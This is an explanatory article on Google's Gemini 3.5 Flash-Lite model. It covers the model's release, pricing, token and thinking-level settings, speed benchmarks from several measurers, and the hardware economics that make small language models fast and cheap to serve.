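# Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: speed, price and intended uses

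## What Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is a small language model that Google released on 21 July 2026. It takes in text, images, audio and video, and it writes text. Google sells it as the fastest and cheapest model in its Gemini 3.5 series, for high-volume work that rarely needs the best model available, such as sorting messages or copying figures out of invoices. Google DeepMind's model card, a fact sheet titled *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), lists typical tasks including translation, classification and "agentic workflows", meaning jobs that a model carries out in several steps.

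The model is proprietary, and customers cannot download it. Their programs send requests to Google's servers through an application programming interface (API), and Google charges by the amount of text the model receives and produces.

### Tokens, reasoning, context window and agents

That charge and nearly every other figure about the model are based on tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so a 500-word page is about 600 to 850 tokens. Images, audio and video are also converted to tokens. A small image counts as 258 tokens, a second of audio as 32 and a second of video as 263. A ten-minute phone call is therefore 19,200 tokens, plus the tokens in any question about it.

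Google charges different rates for input and output tokens, so the cost of a job depends on how many of each it uses. Input tokens are everything a customer sends with a request, including the question, any files and any standing instructions. Output tokens are what the model writes. A shop that sends a 300-word complaint and wants one label back, "refund" or "delivery", uses several hundred input tokens and one or two output tokens. A request for a long story uses few input tokens and many output tokens.

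Before it answers, the model can generate working that the reader doesn't see, made up of reasoning tokens (Google calls them thinking tokens). Google bills these as output. For example, to count the days between 3 March and 21 July, the model might write out the 28 days left in March, then 30, 31 and 30 for the next three months, then 21 for July, and add them up. The visible answer, "140 days", is a few tokens long, but the working could be several dozen.

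Developers control how much reasoning Flash-Lite does through a setting called the thinking level, which can be minimal, low, medium or high. The default is minimal. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, Google Cloud's specification page for business customers, recommends minimal for classification, request routing and data extraction.

The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. For Flash-Lite it is 1,048,576 tokens, or about one million. By Google's rule of thumb, that is between 630,000 and 840,000 English words, the length of several long novels. The window can also hold about 8.4 hours of audio. Its size is a poor guide to how well the model uses what is in it, and on Google's long-context test Flash-Lite scores far lower at a million tokens than at 128,000.

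An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). To check whether a supplier has overcharged, an agent might search a mailbox for the invoice, open the matching order, run a short script to compare the two and write up what it found. A subagent does one part of such a job under the direction of another model. In an example from Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, a larger model acts as the "master agent" and Flash-Lite works under it to produce 25 different web page designs.

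Google Cloud advises a medium or high thinking level for subagents that write code or call outside services, because at the minimal level the model may stop using its tools before it finishes a multi-step task. The default level is tuned for sorting and extraction, so developers who want the agent that Google emphasized at launch have to raise the level and pay for the extra tokens.

### The release of 21 July 2026

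Google released three models that day. Gemini 3.6 Flash is a mid-sized general model that succeeds 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber is a version of 3.5 Flash further trained to find and repair security flaws in software. Google restricted it to governments and selected partners because attackers could also use it to find flaws. Flash-Lite was the smaller of the two models that Google opened to everyone. Developers could use it through the API from the first day, the public could use it in the Gemini app, and Google began adding it to Google Search.

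Google did not release the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro with the other three models. It was still testing Pro with partners and promised it for "as soon as it's ready". The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* cited a Bloomberg report that Pro was months behind schedule while Google worked on its coding ability. Nothing had changed by early October, when Android Authority's *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) still treated 3.1 Pro as Google's most recent advanced reasoning model.

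Google described the July release in terms of efficiency. It argued that companies that make serious use of agents need models that use fewer tokens, respond sooner and fail less often. Its figures on token use all concern 3.6 Flash, which used 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash across one large set of tests. For Flash-Lite, Google gave a speed, a price and benchmark scores, but not the number of tokens the model uses on a job. The cost of a job depends on that number as well as the price per token, so the price alone isn't enough to estimate it.

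Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* described AI companies as shifting from competing for benchmark records to competing to offer the best model for the least money. It attributed the shift to pressure from open models, which anyone can download and which are often cheaper to run, and presented Flash-Lite as a model for agents that carry out millions of fairly simple tasks. This account fits the market, but the headline's "cheaper" is more accurate for 3.6 Flash, whose output price is below that of 3.5 Flash. Flash-Lite is cheaper than the larger models in its family but costs more per token than the Flash-Lite it replaced.

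The Decoder was more critical, arguing that Google had released another efficiency update because it had no top-end model ready. Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google's technical staff, replied to critics on X that the aim had always been efficiency, usability and lower cost. These explanations can both be true, and either way, a customer with ten million receipts to read would not have used a Pro model.

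### Google's tiers and the earlier Flash-Lite models

Through the Gemini 3 series, Google offered its general models in three tiers: Pro for the hardest problems, Flash in the middle, and Flash-Lite for the lowest price and shortest wait. The Gemini app uses the same tiers. According to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, people without a subscription have had only Flash-Lite since 9 October 2026, the AI Plus plan adds Flash, and the two more expensive plans add Pro. Google does not give a version number there. Mehta reported that free users would get the older 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is hard to reconcile with Google's statement in July that 3.5 Flash-Lite was in the app for everyone.

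The version numbers do not move together across tiers, which is why 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite came out on the same day. Within the Flash-Lite tier the recent order is simple:

| Model | Date |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 (preview) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 |

The middle model, 3.1 Flash-Lite, is the natural point of comparison. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) introduced it in much the same terms as its successor, as the fastest and most cost-efficient model of its series, and suggested it for bulk translation and for screening user posts. Google DeepMind states that 3.5 Flash-Lite is "based on" 3.1 Flash-Lite, and refers readers to the older model's card for the newer model's architecture, training data and hardware. Google does not explain in the newer model's card how it raised the scores in the 140 days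 between the two releases.

Google's migration guide, *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*, recommends 3.5 Flash-Lite as the replacement for both 3.1 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash, an older model from the larger Flash tier. Small language models can often replace medium-sized ones from the year before.

By November 2026 the same guide listed 3.5 Flash-Lite as a "previous-generation" release still available for production use. Google was also phasing out the three-tier naming. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) explains that Google named its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements, and that Hydrogen, the model for fast, inexpensive everyday work, sits below Carbon and Argon.

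### Specification

Most of the details below come from Google Cloud. The knowledge cutoff, the last month covered by the model's training information, comes from Google DeepMind.

| Property | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|
| Input | Text, images, audio, video |
| Output | Text only |
| Context window | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Longest output | 65,536 tokens |
| Images in one request | Up to 3,000 |
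| Video in one request | About 1 hour without sound, 45 minutes with sound |
| Knowledge cutoff | March 2026 |
| Thinking levels | Minimal (default), low, medium, high |
| Status | General availability |
| Retirement | 21 July 2027 or later |

The output limit is roughly 40,000 to 50,000 English words, far more than a classification or extraction job will use. "General availability" means that Google offers the model as a finished product for live services, whereas a preview may still change. The retirement date is the earliest possible one, so Google will keep the model running for at least a year after release. Companies that have built a service on the model can rely on it until then, but may afterward have to test their prompts again on a newer model.

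Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether the model supports computer use, the ability to operate a screen by clicking and typing as a person would. The launch post and the migration guide both describe it as built in, but a developer page from July, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, lists it as not supported. The July page is probably wrong or out of date, because the migration guide still described computer use as built in months later.

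The other is that developers lose some control over randomness. Earlier Gemini models let them set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each token is, and people who wanted the same label for the same message every time would turn it down. Flash-Lite ignores the setting. In its migration guide, Google advises developers to write explicit rules into the standing instructions instead. That may be enough for many jobs, but instructions are a weaker guarantee of consistency than a low temperature, and consistency matters a good deal to someone who labels messages by the million.

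### What Google claims, and who measured it

Google's case for the model comes down to three claims:

- It generates 350 output tokens per second, which makes it the fastest model in the 3.5 series.
- It has the lowest price in the 3.5 series, at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.
- Its quality is much better than that of 3.1 Flash-Lite, at every thinking level.

Google compares the model's quality with that of its predecessor, 3.1 Flash-Lite, but compares its speed and price with the rest of the 3.5 series. In July 2026, Pro had not been released and Cyber was closed to ordinary customers, so the only other 3.5 model available to them was 3.5 Flash, a larger model from a more expensive tier. A Flash-Lite model would have little purpose if it were not faster and cheaper than Flash. Customers already using 3.1 Flash-Lite would need to know whether the new model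 is faster and cheaper than theirs, which Google does not state in the launch post, though the model card lists the two models' prices side by side.

The speed figure comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that measures and publishes the quality, speed and cost of AI models from many developers. Its best-known product is the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into a single score. The company occasionally revises the index, so scores are comparable only within the same version. Google also relied on Artificial Analysis in March, when it announced that 3.1 Flash-Lite produced output 45% faster than 2.5 Flash.

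An outside measurement is better evidence than a developer's own, though Google chose which number to publish. In one place Google credits the 350 tokens per second to the "Artificial Analysis Index", but that index scores quality, and output speed is a separate measurement. Google also didn't state the thinking level used for the figure or how long a user waits for the first token.

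## Speed: tokens per second, waiting time and time per task

Google bases its claim that Flash-Lite is the fastest model in the 3.5 series on one number, 350 output tokens per second, which measures how quickly the model produces text once it has started. Users also have to wait for the output to start, and the total time for a task depends on how much the model writes, including any reasoning. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

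### Four measures of speed

Output speed is the number of tokens a model generates per second once it starts generating. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* used this definition, measuring from the arrival of the first piece of the response. The company has since changed the definition, which affects the later readings below.

Time to first token is the number of seconds between sending a request and receiving the first token of any kind. It includes network travel time and the time the model takes to read the input, so it grows with input length. *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni* (Batra, 2026) describes a small test from May in which 3.1 Flash-Lite had to find an access code hidden in about 524,000 tokens of filler text. The reply was only a few tokens long but took 5.24 seconds. With a one-line prompt, the same model began its reply after 0.62 seconds.

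Time to first answer token is the wait until the visible answer begins, including any time spent reasoning. With Gemini models, a user often can't tell the two waits apart. Google lets developers request summaries of the hidden reasoning as it happens, but otherwise they receive nothing until the answer starts.

Time per task is the average number of minutes a model takes to complete one task in Artificial Analysis's test set. The company calculates this figure rather than timing the test runs. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, it divides the reasoning and answer tokens the model uses per task by the model's output speed, then weights the results in the same way as the Intelligence Index.

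The older 3.1 Flash-Lite is fast by one of these measures and slow by another. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it at 363 tokens per second, against a median of 116 for models at similar prices. But its first token took 4.78 seconds to arrive, against a median of 1.70. A model that matched both medians and did no reasoning would finish a 200-token answer in 3.4 seconds, while Flash-Lite would take 5.3. Flash-Lite would finish first only on answers longer than about 525 tokens.

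### Working out a response time

NVIDIA, the chip maker, defines the total time for a request as the time to first token plus the time spent generating. The generation time is the number of tokens divided by the output speed, which gives a usable estimate:

response time ≈ time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / output speed

The example is a 200-token answer, roughly a long paragraph, from a model that starts after 0.6 seconds and writes 350 tokens per second. The second column adds 2,000 reasoning tokens.

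| | No reasoning | 2,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Reasoning | 0 s | 5.7 s |
| Writing the answer | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Total | 1.2 s | 6.9 s |

The output speed is identical in both columns, yet the second response takes almost six times as long. The IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, tells testers comparing systems to control for output length or divide their results by it.

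If the model only has to return a one-token label, the whole response takes just over 0.6 seconds, and doubling the output speed would save less than two thousandths of a second. So for the sorting and routing jobs that Google recommends Flash-Lite for, the output speed of 350 tokens per second has almost no effect on how long one request takes.

Companies with large jobs care more about throughput, the total work a service completes across all requests. Artificial Analysis measures it separately from the speed of a single request, by adding up the tokens from every request running at once. Summarizing ten million receipts one after another, at 1.2 seconds each, would take 139 days. With a thousand requests running at a time, it would take about three hours and 20 minutes, provided Google's limits on the account allowed it and nothing slowed down. Google's developer guide says Flash-Lite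 has the highest throughput in the 3.5 family but gives no figure for it, and the figure of 350 tokens per second does not measure throughput.

### Where the 350 figure comes from

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) adds detail missing from Google's launch post, reporting that 3.5 Flash-Lite ran at 350 tokens per second at its high thinking level in pre-release tests. 3.6 Flash reached 304 in the same tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 3.5 Flash at just over 280 when it came out in May.

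Flash-Lite is therefore the fastest model in the series, as Google claims. It generates text about 15% faster than 3.6 Flash, which was released alongside it, a modest margin for a model from a lower tier.

Artificial Analysis tries to measure the speed that ordinary customers experience, rather than the hardware's maximum. But it tested this model before they had access, so the figure is weak evidence of how the service would perform under their traffic. Google doesn't promise a particular speed. In its model card, Google DeepMind gives no speed figure and warns of "occasional slowness or timeout issues".

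### Later readings

By late November, Artificial Analysis listed the model at 327 tokens per second. Vercel, a web hosting company that also routes customers' requests to AI models, publishes median speeds from that live traffic. At about the same date, its median for Flash-Lite was 409 tokens per second through one Google service and 353 through another.

The table compares these readings with those for 3.1 Flash-Lite, in output tokens per second. Vercel's figure for the older model is for the Google model it lists at $0.25 and $1.50 per million tokens, which are the prices of 3.1 Flash-Lite.

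| Measurement | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | Thinking level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, at launch | 350 (July) | 363 (March) | High for 3.5; probably high for 3.1 |
| Artificial Analysis, late October | | 363 | Not stated |
| Artificial Analysis, November, new method | 327 | 317 | Not stated |
| Vercel, live traffic, late November | 353 and 409 | 254 | Whatever customers chose |

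Artificial Analysis changed its method between reporting 350 and 327 tokens per second, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the model slowed down. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* dates the change to 3 November 2026. Until then, the headline speed was the median over three days for prompts of about 10,000 tokens. It is now a five-day average across prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and agent tasks with several steps, all run while other requests are in progress. A request that fails on the provider's side now counts as a speed of zero.

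The most important change here is that Artificial Analysis now calculates output speed by dividing the tokens by the full length of the request, including the wait for the first token. Suppose a model waits 0.6 seconds and then writes 3,000 tokens at 350 per second. The old method would give a speed of 350, but the new one would give 327 because it counts 9.2 seconds instead of 8.6. The exact match is a coincidence, but the example shows that the model may not have slowed down at all. The November figures already include the first wait, so using them in the formula above would count it twice.

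The older model's readings support this explanation. 3.1 Flash-Lite ran at 363 tokens per second in March and again in late October, then at 317 under the new method in November. The reading had not changed in almost eight months, so a 13% drop within a few weeks looks like the effect of the new method.

Batra's test shows how much the definition can matter on short outputs. In his first run, 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a 472-token essay in 3.01 seconds from start to finish, or 157 tokens per second. In a second run, with the same prompt on the same day, the text began after 0.62 seconds and ended after 2.00. If that essay was about as long as the first, the model wrote about 340 tokens per second once it had started, close to the published figure. The total time also differed by a second between the two runs.

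Vercel's figures vary for other reasons. Its customers send prompts of different lengths and use different thinking levels, and nobody makes sure that two models get the same work. The 16% gap between two Google services running the same model is larger than any difference between the two generations of Flash-Lite in Artificial Analysis's tests. A developer can probably expect 300 to 400 tokens per second, and less on short answers if the wait is included.

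### Speed per token compared with 3.1 Flash-Lite

The 363 tokens per second for 3.1 Flash-Lite comes from Google's model card of March 2026. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) confirms that Artificial Analysis supplied the figure. The new model was therefore about 4% slower per token at launch than 3.1 Flash-Lite had been at its launch. Under the new method in November, the new model was 3% faster. The readings vary so much that differences this small amount to a tie.

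Google's March table also lists 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 366 tokens per second. The three generations of Flash-Lite ran at 366, 363 and 350, so the tier's speed has hardly changed. The 45% increase that Google announced for 3.1 Flash-Lite in March was relative to 2.5 Flash, which ran at 249. The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter* reported at the time that the new model only matched the speed of the previous Flash-Lite.

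In Vercel's live traffic, by contrast, the new model is between 39% and 61% faster than the old one. Artificial Analysis is better for comparing models because it sends the same prompts to every service in each round of tests. Vercel's gap could reflect a real advantage under everyday load, or just that the customers who have stayed on the older model send it different work. One would also expect a tie because Google built the new model on the old one.

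### Thinking levels and the wait for an answer

The thinking level affects waiting time much more than any of these differences in output speed. Google says minimal, the default for both Flash-Lite models, is equivalent to no thinking for most requests, but doesn't guarantee that the model won't reason. Low keeps delay and cost down, high allows the deepest reasoning, and medium balances the two. At high, the amount of reasoning depends on the difficulty of the request, and Google warns that the visible answer may take much longer to begin.

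Jacey (2026), in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Thinking Levels*, measured the effect on launch day for EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models. The test had nine tasks, including extracting data from an invoice, calling tools in sequence and repairing code, and each model did every task three times at each level tested. These are the average response times for the two models that Google had just released:

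| Thinking level | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Medium | Not tested | 5.1 s |
| High | 4.2 s | 5.3 s |

Flash-Lite used about 920 reasoning tokens per task at high and none at minimal. The formula predicts that these extra tokens, at 350 per second, should add 2.6 seconds, which is close to the measured difference of 2.4 seconds.

At the minimal setting, the visible answers averaged about 110 tokens, which take 0.3 seconds to write at 350 tokens per second. Most of the 1.8 seconds was therefore spent on other things, such as network delays, reading the input and restarting after each tool call.

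The two models also have different default levels, medium for 3.6 Flash and minimal for Flash-Lite. A developer who switches from 3.6 Flash to Flash-Lite without changing the settings therefore goes from 5.1 seconds to 1.8. More than two-thirds of that improvement comes from the change of level, as 3.6 Flash takes only 2.8 seconds at minimal. Flash-Lite is still the "fastest in the series" when both models run at minimal, but its lead is then about a second.

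Jacey also found a case that shows why Google hedges about the minimal level. One request to 3.6 Flash at that level, in a harder set of tasks, produced 62,916 reasoning tokens and took 209 seconds. Jacey had no explanation for it. That is 301 tokens per second, almost exactly the output speed Artificial Analysis had measured for 3.6 Flash, so the long wait was due to the number of tokens. Nothing similar turned up for Flash-Lite, but it seems sensible to set an output limit and a timeout.

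In late November, Artificial Analysis reported that Flash-Lite took 4.38 seconds to produce its first answer token, while Vercel reported a median of 0.5 to 0.6 seconds to the first token. These figures can both be right, and the effect of reasoning explains the apparent contradiction. Artificial Analysis measures the time to the first token of the visible answer and averages over several kinds of work, some with 100,000 tokens of input. Vercel measures the time to the first token of any kind and takes the median across its customers' requests.

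Different thinking levels probably account for most of the gap. Artificial Analysis doesn't name the level for its November reading, but a wait of 4.38 seconds is hard to explain without reasoning. If the model starts after 0.6 seconds, the remaining 3.8 seconds would be enough for about 1,300 reasoning tokens at 350 per second, somewhat more than Jacey saw at high. Reading long inputs would account for part of the wait, but Batra's test suggests that 100,000 tokens add only about a second. Vercel's customers have probably left most of their requests at minimal, since hidden reasoning at high would usually delay the first token by seconds.

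A developer who uses Flash-Lite to label messages can therefore expect to wait about half a second. One who sets it to high for an agent should expect to wait several seconds at each step that needs substantial reasoning.

### Why tasks took less time in July

The new model is no faster per token than the old one. But Artificial Analysis reported in July that its time per task, measured at the high setting, had dropped from 1.0 to 0.6 minutes. The company attributed the drop to more economical use of tokens and fast output, though its own numbers support only the first explanation.

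The average output per task fell from 20,000 tokens to 13,000. Dividing by the launch speeds gives:

- 3.1 Flash-Lite: 20,000 / 363 ≈ 55 seconds, or 0.92 minutes
- 3.5 Flash-Lite: 13,000 / 350 ≈ 37 seconds, or 0.62 minutes

These are close to the published 1.0 and 0.6. The older model's result is a little low, perhaps because Artificial Analysis rounded the token counts or because the model was running slightly below 363 tokens per second when the company made the comparison.

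The new model finished sooner because it wrote less. At its predecessor's speed of 363 tokens per second, it would have taken 36 seconds to write its 13,000 tokens. By this estimate, shorter output saved 19 seconds and the lower speed added about one. Similarly, using 35% fewer tokens would reduce the predecessor's published time of 1.0 minutes to 0.65, close to the new model's 0.6, and rounding could easily explain the difference.

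The published figures show a fall of 40%, and the estimate from tokens and speed gives 33%. Both are smaller than the "nearly a 50% reduction" that Artificial Analysis described and the halving it claimed in its headline.

The calculation also leaves out all the time when the model isn't generating text. In July that included the wait for the first token, which an agent goes through at every step. Ten waits of 0.6 seconds would add six seconds to a 37-second task. Time spent running tools, such as a search or a code test, is excluded too, as is any time lost to failed requests.

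These gaps between steps can matter more than output speed. In another of Batra's tests, models had to add up salaries by looking up employees one at a time. 3.1 Flash-Lite took 6.98 seconds and 3.5 Flash at minimal took 3.05, although both made the same six tool calls and reached the same answer. In his essay test, 3.1 Flash-Lite had been faster. He ran each test only once, so the exact times don't mean much. Time per task, as Artificial Analysis calculated it in July, would not have shown this kind of difference.

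### The reversal in November

By November the order had changed. Artificial Analysis had moved to a newer version of its Intelligence Index with different tasks, as well as to the new way of measuring speed. Its results for 3.5 Flash-Lite and those for 3.1 Flash-Lite were:

| Measure | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed | 327 tokens/s | 317 tokens/s |
| Time to first answer token | 4.38 s | 8.12 s |
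| Time per task | 1.5 min | 0.8 min |

The new model generates tokens slightly faster than the old one and starts answering in about half the time, but it takes nearly twice as long to finish a task, again because it writes more. Multiplying time per task by output speed gives about 29,000 tokens per task for the new model and 15,000 for the old one. Over the whole test set, the new model generated 43.8 million tokens and the old one 32.4 million. This gap is smaller, at 35%, presumably because the index gives more weight to the tasks on which the new model writes most.

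The new model may write more here because it continues with tasks that the old one leaves unfinished. A model that stops early uses few tokens and so records a short time. The November index relies heavily on long agent tasks, and the new model scores 12 on it, against 6 for the old one. The two models may also have run at different thinking levels, which Artificial Analysis does not state.

3.5 Flash-Lite finished tasks sooner than its predecessor in the July tests but not in the November ones. Their output speeds are so close that the model that writes less will finish first, and which model writes less depends on the task.

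## Why a small model is fast and cheap to run

A language model's speed depends largely on how much data its chips have to fetch from memory for each token. A small model needs less data per token, so it generates text faster on the same hardware, and each chip can serve more customers at once.

### Prefill and decode

A model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in memory beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. *All About Rooflines*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online book about running models on Google's chips, lists three limits on this work: how fast the hardware can calculate, how fast it can move data, and how much data its memory can hold.

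Serving a request takes two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the processor can fetch each weight once and use it on every token. The model also saves some intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for every token it writes.

The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the processor must fetch the weights again, along with the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain that the processor uses the fetched weights for only one token before the next step, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that in Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, decode needs roughly 100 times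 as much data per calculation as prefill.

Batra's timings imply a similar gap for 3.1 Flash-Lite, which read the long prompt containing the hidden access code at about 113,000 tokens per second but wrote at only about 340.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has 10 billion weights of one byte each, or 10 GB in total, and runs on a chip that can fetch 4,000 GB per second from memory and perform 1,000 trillion operations per second. A request with about 1,000 tokens of context has a KV cache of 0.1 GB. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of Flash-Lite's size.

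*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives a formula for the shortest possible time per output token:

minimum time per token = (weights + KV cache) / memory bandwidth

Here that is 10.1 / 4,000 seconds, or about 2.5 milliseconds, which allows at most 396 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 20 billion operations, which the chip completes in 0.02 milliseconds. Doubling the chip's calculation speed would therefore not make the model generate tokens any faster. A model with 100 billion weights would need 25 milliseconds per token on the same chip, which allows at most 40 tokens per second.

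Real services don't reach this limit. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar calculation to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large open model, and estimated that the hardware achieved about 30% of its theoretical memory bandwidth. But a large model can also be fast if the provider divides it among enough chips and fetches from all their memories at once. Epoch AI's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that can together fetch 576,000 GB per second. In theory, the rack can fetch a trillion half-byte weights in under a millisecond.

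Long prompts slow decode as well as prefill, because the KV cache grows with every token. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with 16 GB of weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about 0.5 GB at 4,000 tokens and 17 GB at 128,000. The processor therefore has to fetch about twice as much data for each token it writes at 128,000 tokens as at 4,000.

### Serving many users together

When a hundred customers send requests at about the same time, the chip can fetch the weights once per step and use them for all hundred. This is called batching. Each request still has its own KV cache, which the chip has to fetch separately. For the invented model, the theoretical limits are:

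| Requests at once | Data fetched per step | Speed of each request | Total output | Chip cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 GB | 396 tokens/s | 396 tokens/s | $1.40 |
| 10 | 11 GB | 364 tokens/s | 3,600 tokens/s | $0.15 |
| 100 | 20 GB | 200 tokens/s | 20,000 tokens/s | $0.028 |
| 1,000 | 110 GB | 36 tokens/s | 36,000 tokens/s | $0.015 |

The last column covers only decode and assumes that the chip is always busy and rents for $2 an hour, the rough price Reiner Pope used in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. Pope worked on chip design at Google and now runs MatX, a chip startup.

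Raising the batch size from one request to 100 makes each token 50 times cheaper but halves each customer's speed. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 cuts the remaining cost by less than half and each customer's speed by more than 80%. Pope said that serving users without batching can cost up to a thousand times more. He also named batch size as the main reason some coding services can offer a fast mode, at about six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. By his estimate, a new step starts about every 20 milliseconds whether or not the batch is full, so customers don't have to wait long.

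Batching more users together stops saving money once the arithmetic takes as long as fetching data from memory. Epoch AI put that point at about 870 simultaneous users for Kimi K2.6 on its rack, with 8,000-token prompts. Beyond that, adding users would only slow everyone down. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialized chips, also reports that arithmetic can limit decode speed when batches are large.

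A small model can also serve more requests at once without slowing each one down. If each request has to run at 36 tokens per second, the invented model can serve 1,000 at once. A model ten times the size, with the same caches and on the same chip, could serve only about 100. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google runs its smaller models with larger batches while meeting the same targets for response time.

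### Input, output and repeated prompts

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because of the fetching. In the example, prefill takes 20 milliseconds of arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt, or 0.02 milliseconds per input token. When the chip serves one request, each output token takes 2.5 milliseconds of chip time, about 125 times as much. When it serves 100 requests at once, the chip time per output token falls to 0.05 milliseconds, 2.5 times that of an input token.

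Providers' prices also differ less than the costs of a single request would suggest. Pope recalled that output tokens typically cost three to five times as much as input tokens, which he took as a sign that memory limits decoding. The ratio is 8.3 for 3.5 Flash-Lite and was 6 for 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pope argued that competition pushes prices toward costs, but the higher ratio may be a commercial decision, since Google refers to the same architecture for both models.

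The provider can skip part of the prefill when prompts begin with the same text. A shop might send the same 1,000 tokens of instructions before every customer message. If the provider keeps the KV cache for those instructions, it saves 20 milliseconds of arithmetic on each later request and can pass on some of the saving as a discount. The provider can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs, because the stored results for each token depend on everything before it.

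The provider still has to store the cache. Space in the fastest memory is scarce, and Pope suggested that providers move caches to slower, cheaper storage when they keep them for longer. Caching also doesn't speed up decode, since the model still uses the stored results for every token it writes.

### Four ways to make a model cheaper to run

In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights are divided into groups called experts, and a small router chooses a few experts for each token. According to Patel and Singh, the open model Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion of them for each token. This takes about 72% less arithmetic than using all the weights.

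The saving on memory is smaller. All the experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of them. In a large batch, different requests also use different experts, so the chip fetches most of the weights at every step. Pope therefore counts all the weights when estimating fetching time, but only the active ones when estimating arithmetic. He estimates that a sparse model needs a larger batch to make full use of the chip, around 2,000 requests or more for DeepSeek V3, an open model with about 37 billion active weights out of 700 billion.

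Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. In ordinary training, a model learns from the token that came next in a text, while in distillation it also learns from the probabilities the larger model gives to the alternatives. After "The parcel arrived", the larger model might give 40% to "late", 25% to "yesterday" and 10% to "damaged", and the small model learns from all three. This can make a smaller model good enough for the job, though it doesn't make a model of a given size any faster.

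It is hard to say how much of a large model's quality distillation preserves. An early experiment in *Switch Transformers* (2021) preserved about 30% of a large sparse model's quality gain in a model with about a twentieth of the parameters. However, Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that distillation gets very close to the largest model's performance, and that for several generations the new Flash had matched or beaten the previous Pro. Distillation probably doesn't explain all of Flash's improvement, because newer Flash models also have other advantages, such as better training data.

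Lower precision means storing each weight with fewer bits. In the invented example, going from eight bits to four would halve the weights to 5 GB and nearly double the maximum speed for a single request. Patel and Singh cite a method called GPTQ that compresses weights to three or four bits each with little loss of accuracy, and can process a model with 175 billion weights in a few hours of chip time. The intermediate values a model calculates as it runs are harder to compress, because a few of them are around a hundred times larger than the rest.

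Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to predict the next several tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those that match its own. A pass that confirms three tokens replaces three rounds of fetching the weights. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode throughput at a given batch size. The overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times, because the technique doesn't speed up prefill. It relies on spare arithmetic capacity, so the benefit disappears when batches are large enough to use up that capacity.

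Elsworth and colleagues at Google found that the energy used for the median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to improvements in the models and another 1.4-fold to keeping machines busier. They don't break down the 23-fold reduction by technique, and some of it could come from sending more prompts to smaller models.

### What Google has disclosed about Flash-Lite

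Google has not published the number of parameters in 3.5 Flash-Lite. To learn anything about its design, readers have to go from its Google DeepMind model card to the card for 3.1 Flash-Lite. There, Google states that the older model is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the Pro card for the architecture.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Transformers are the standard design for language models. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro from scratch on its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The model card doesn't give a parameter count for Pro either.

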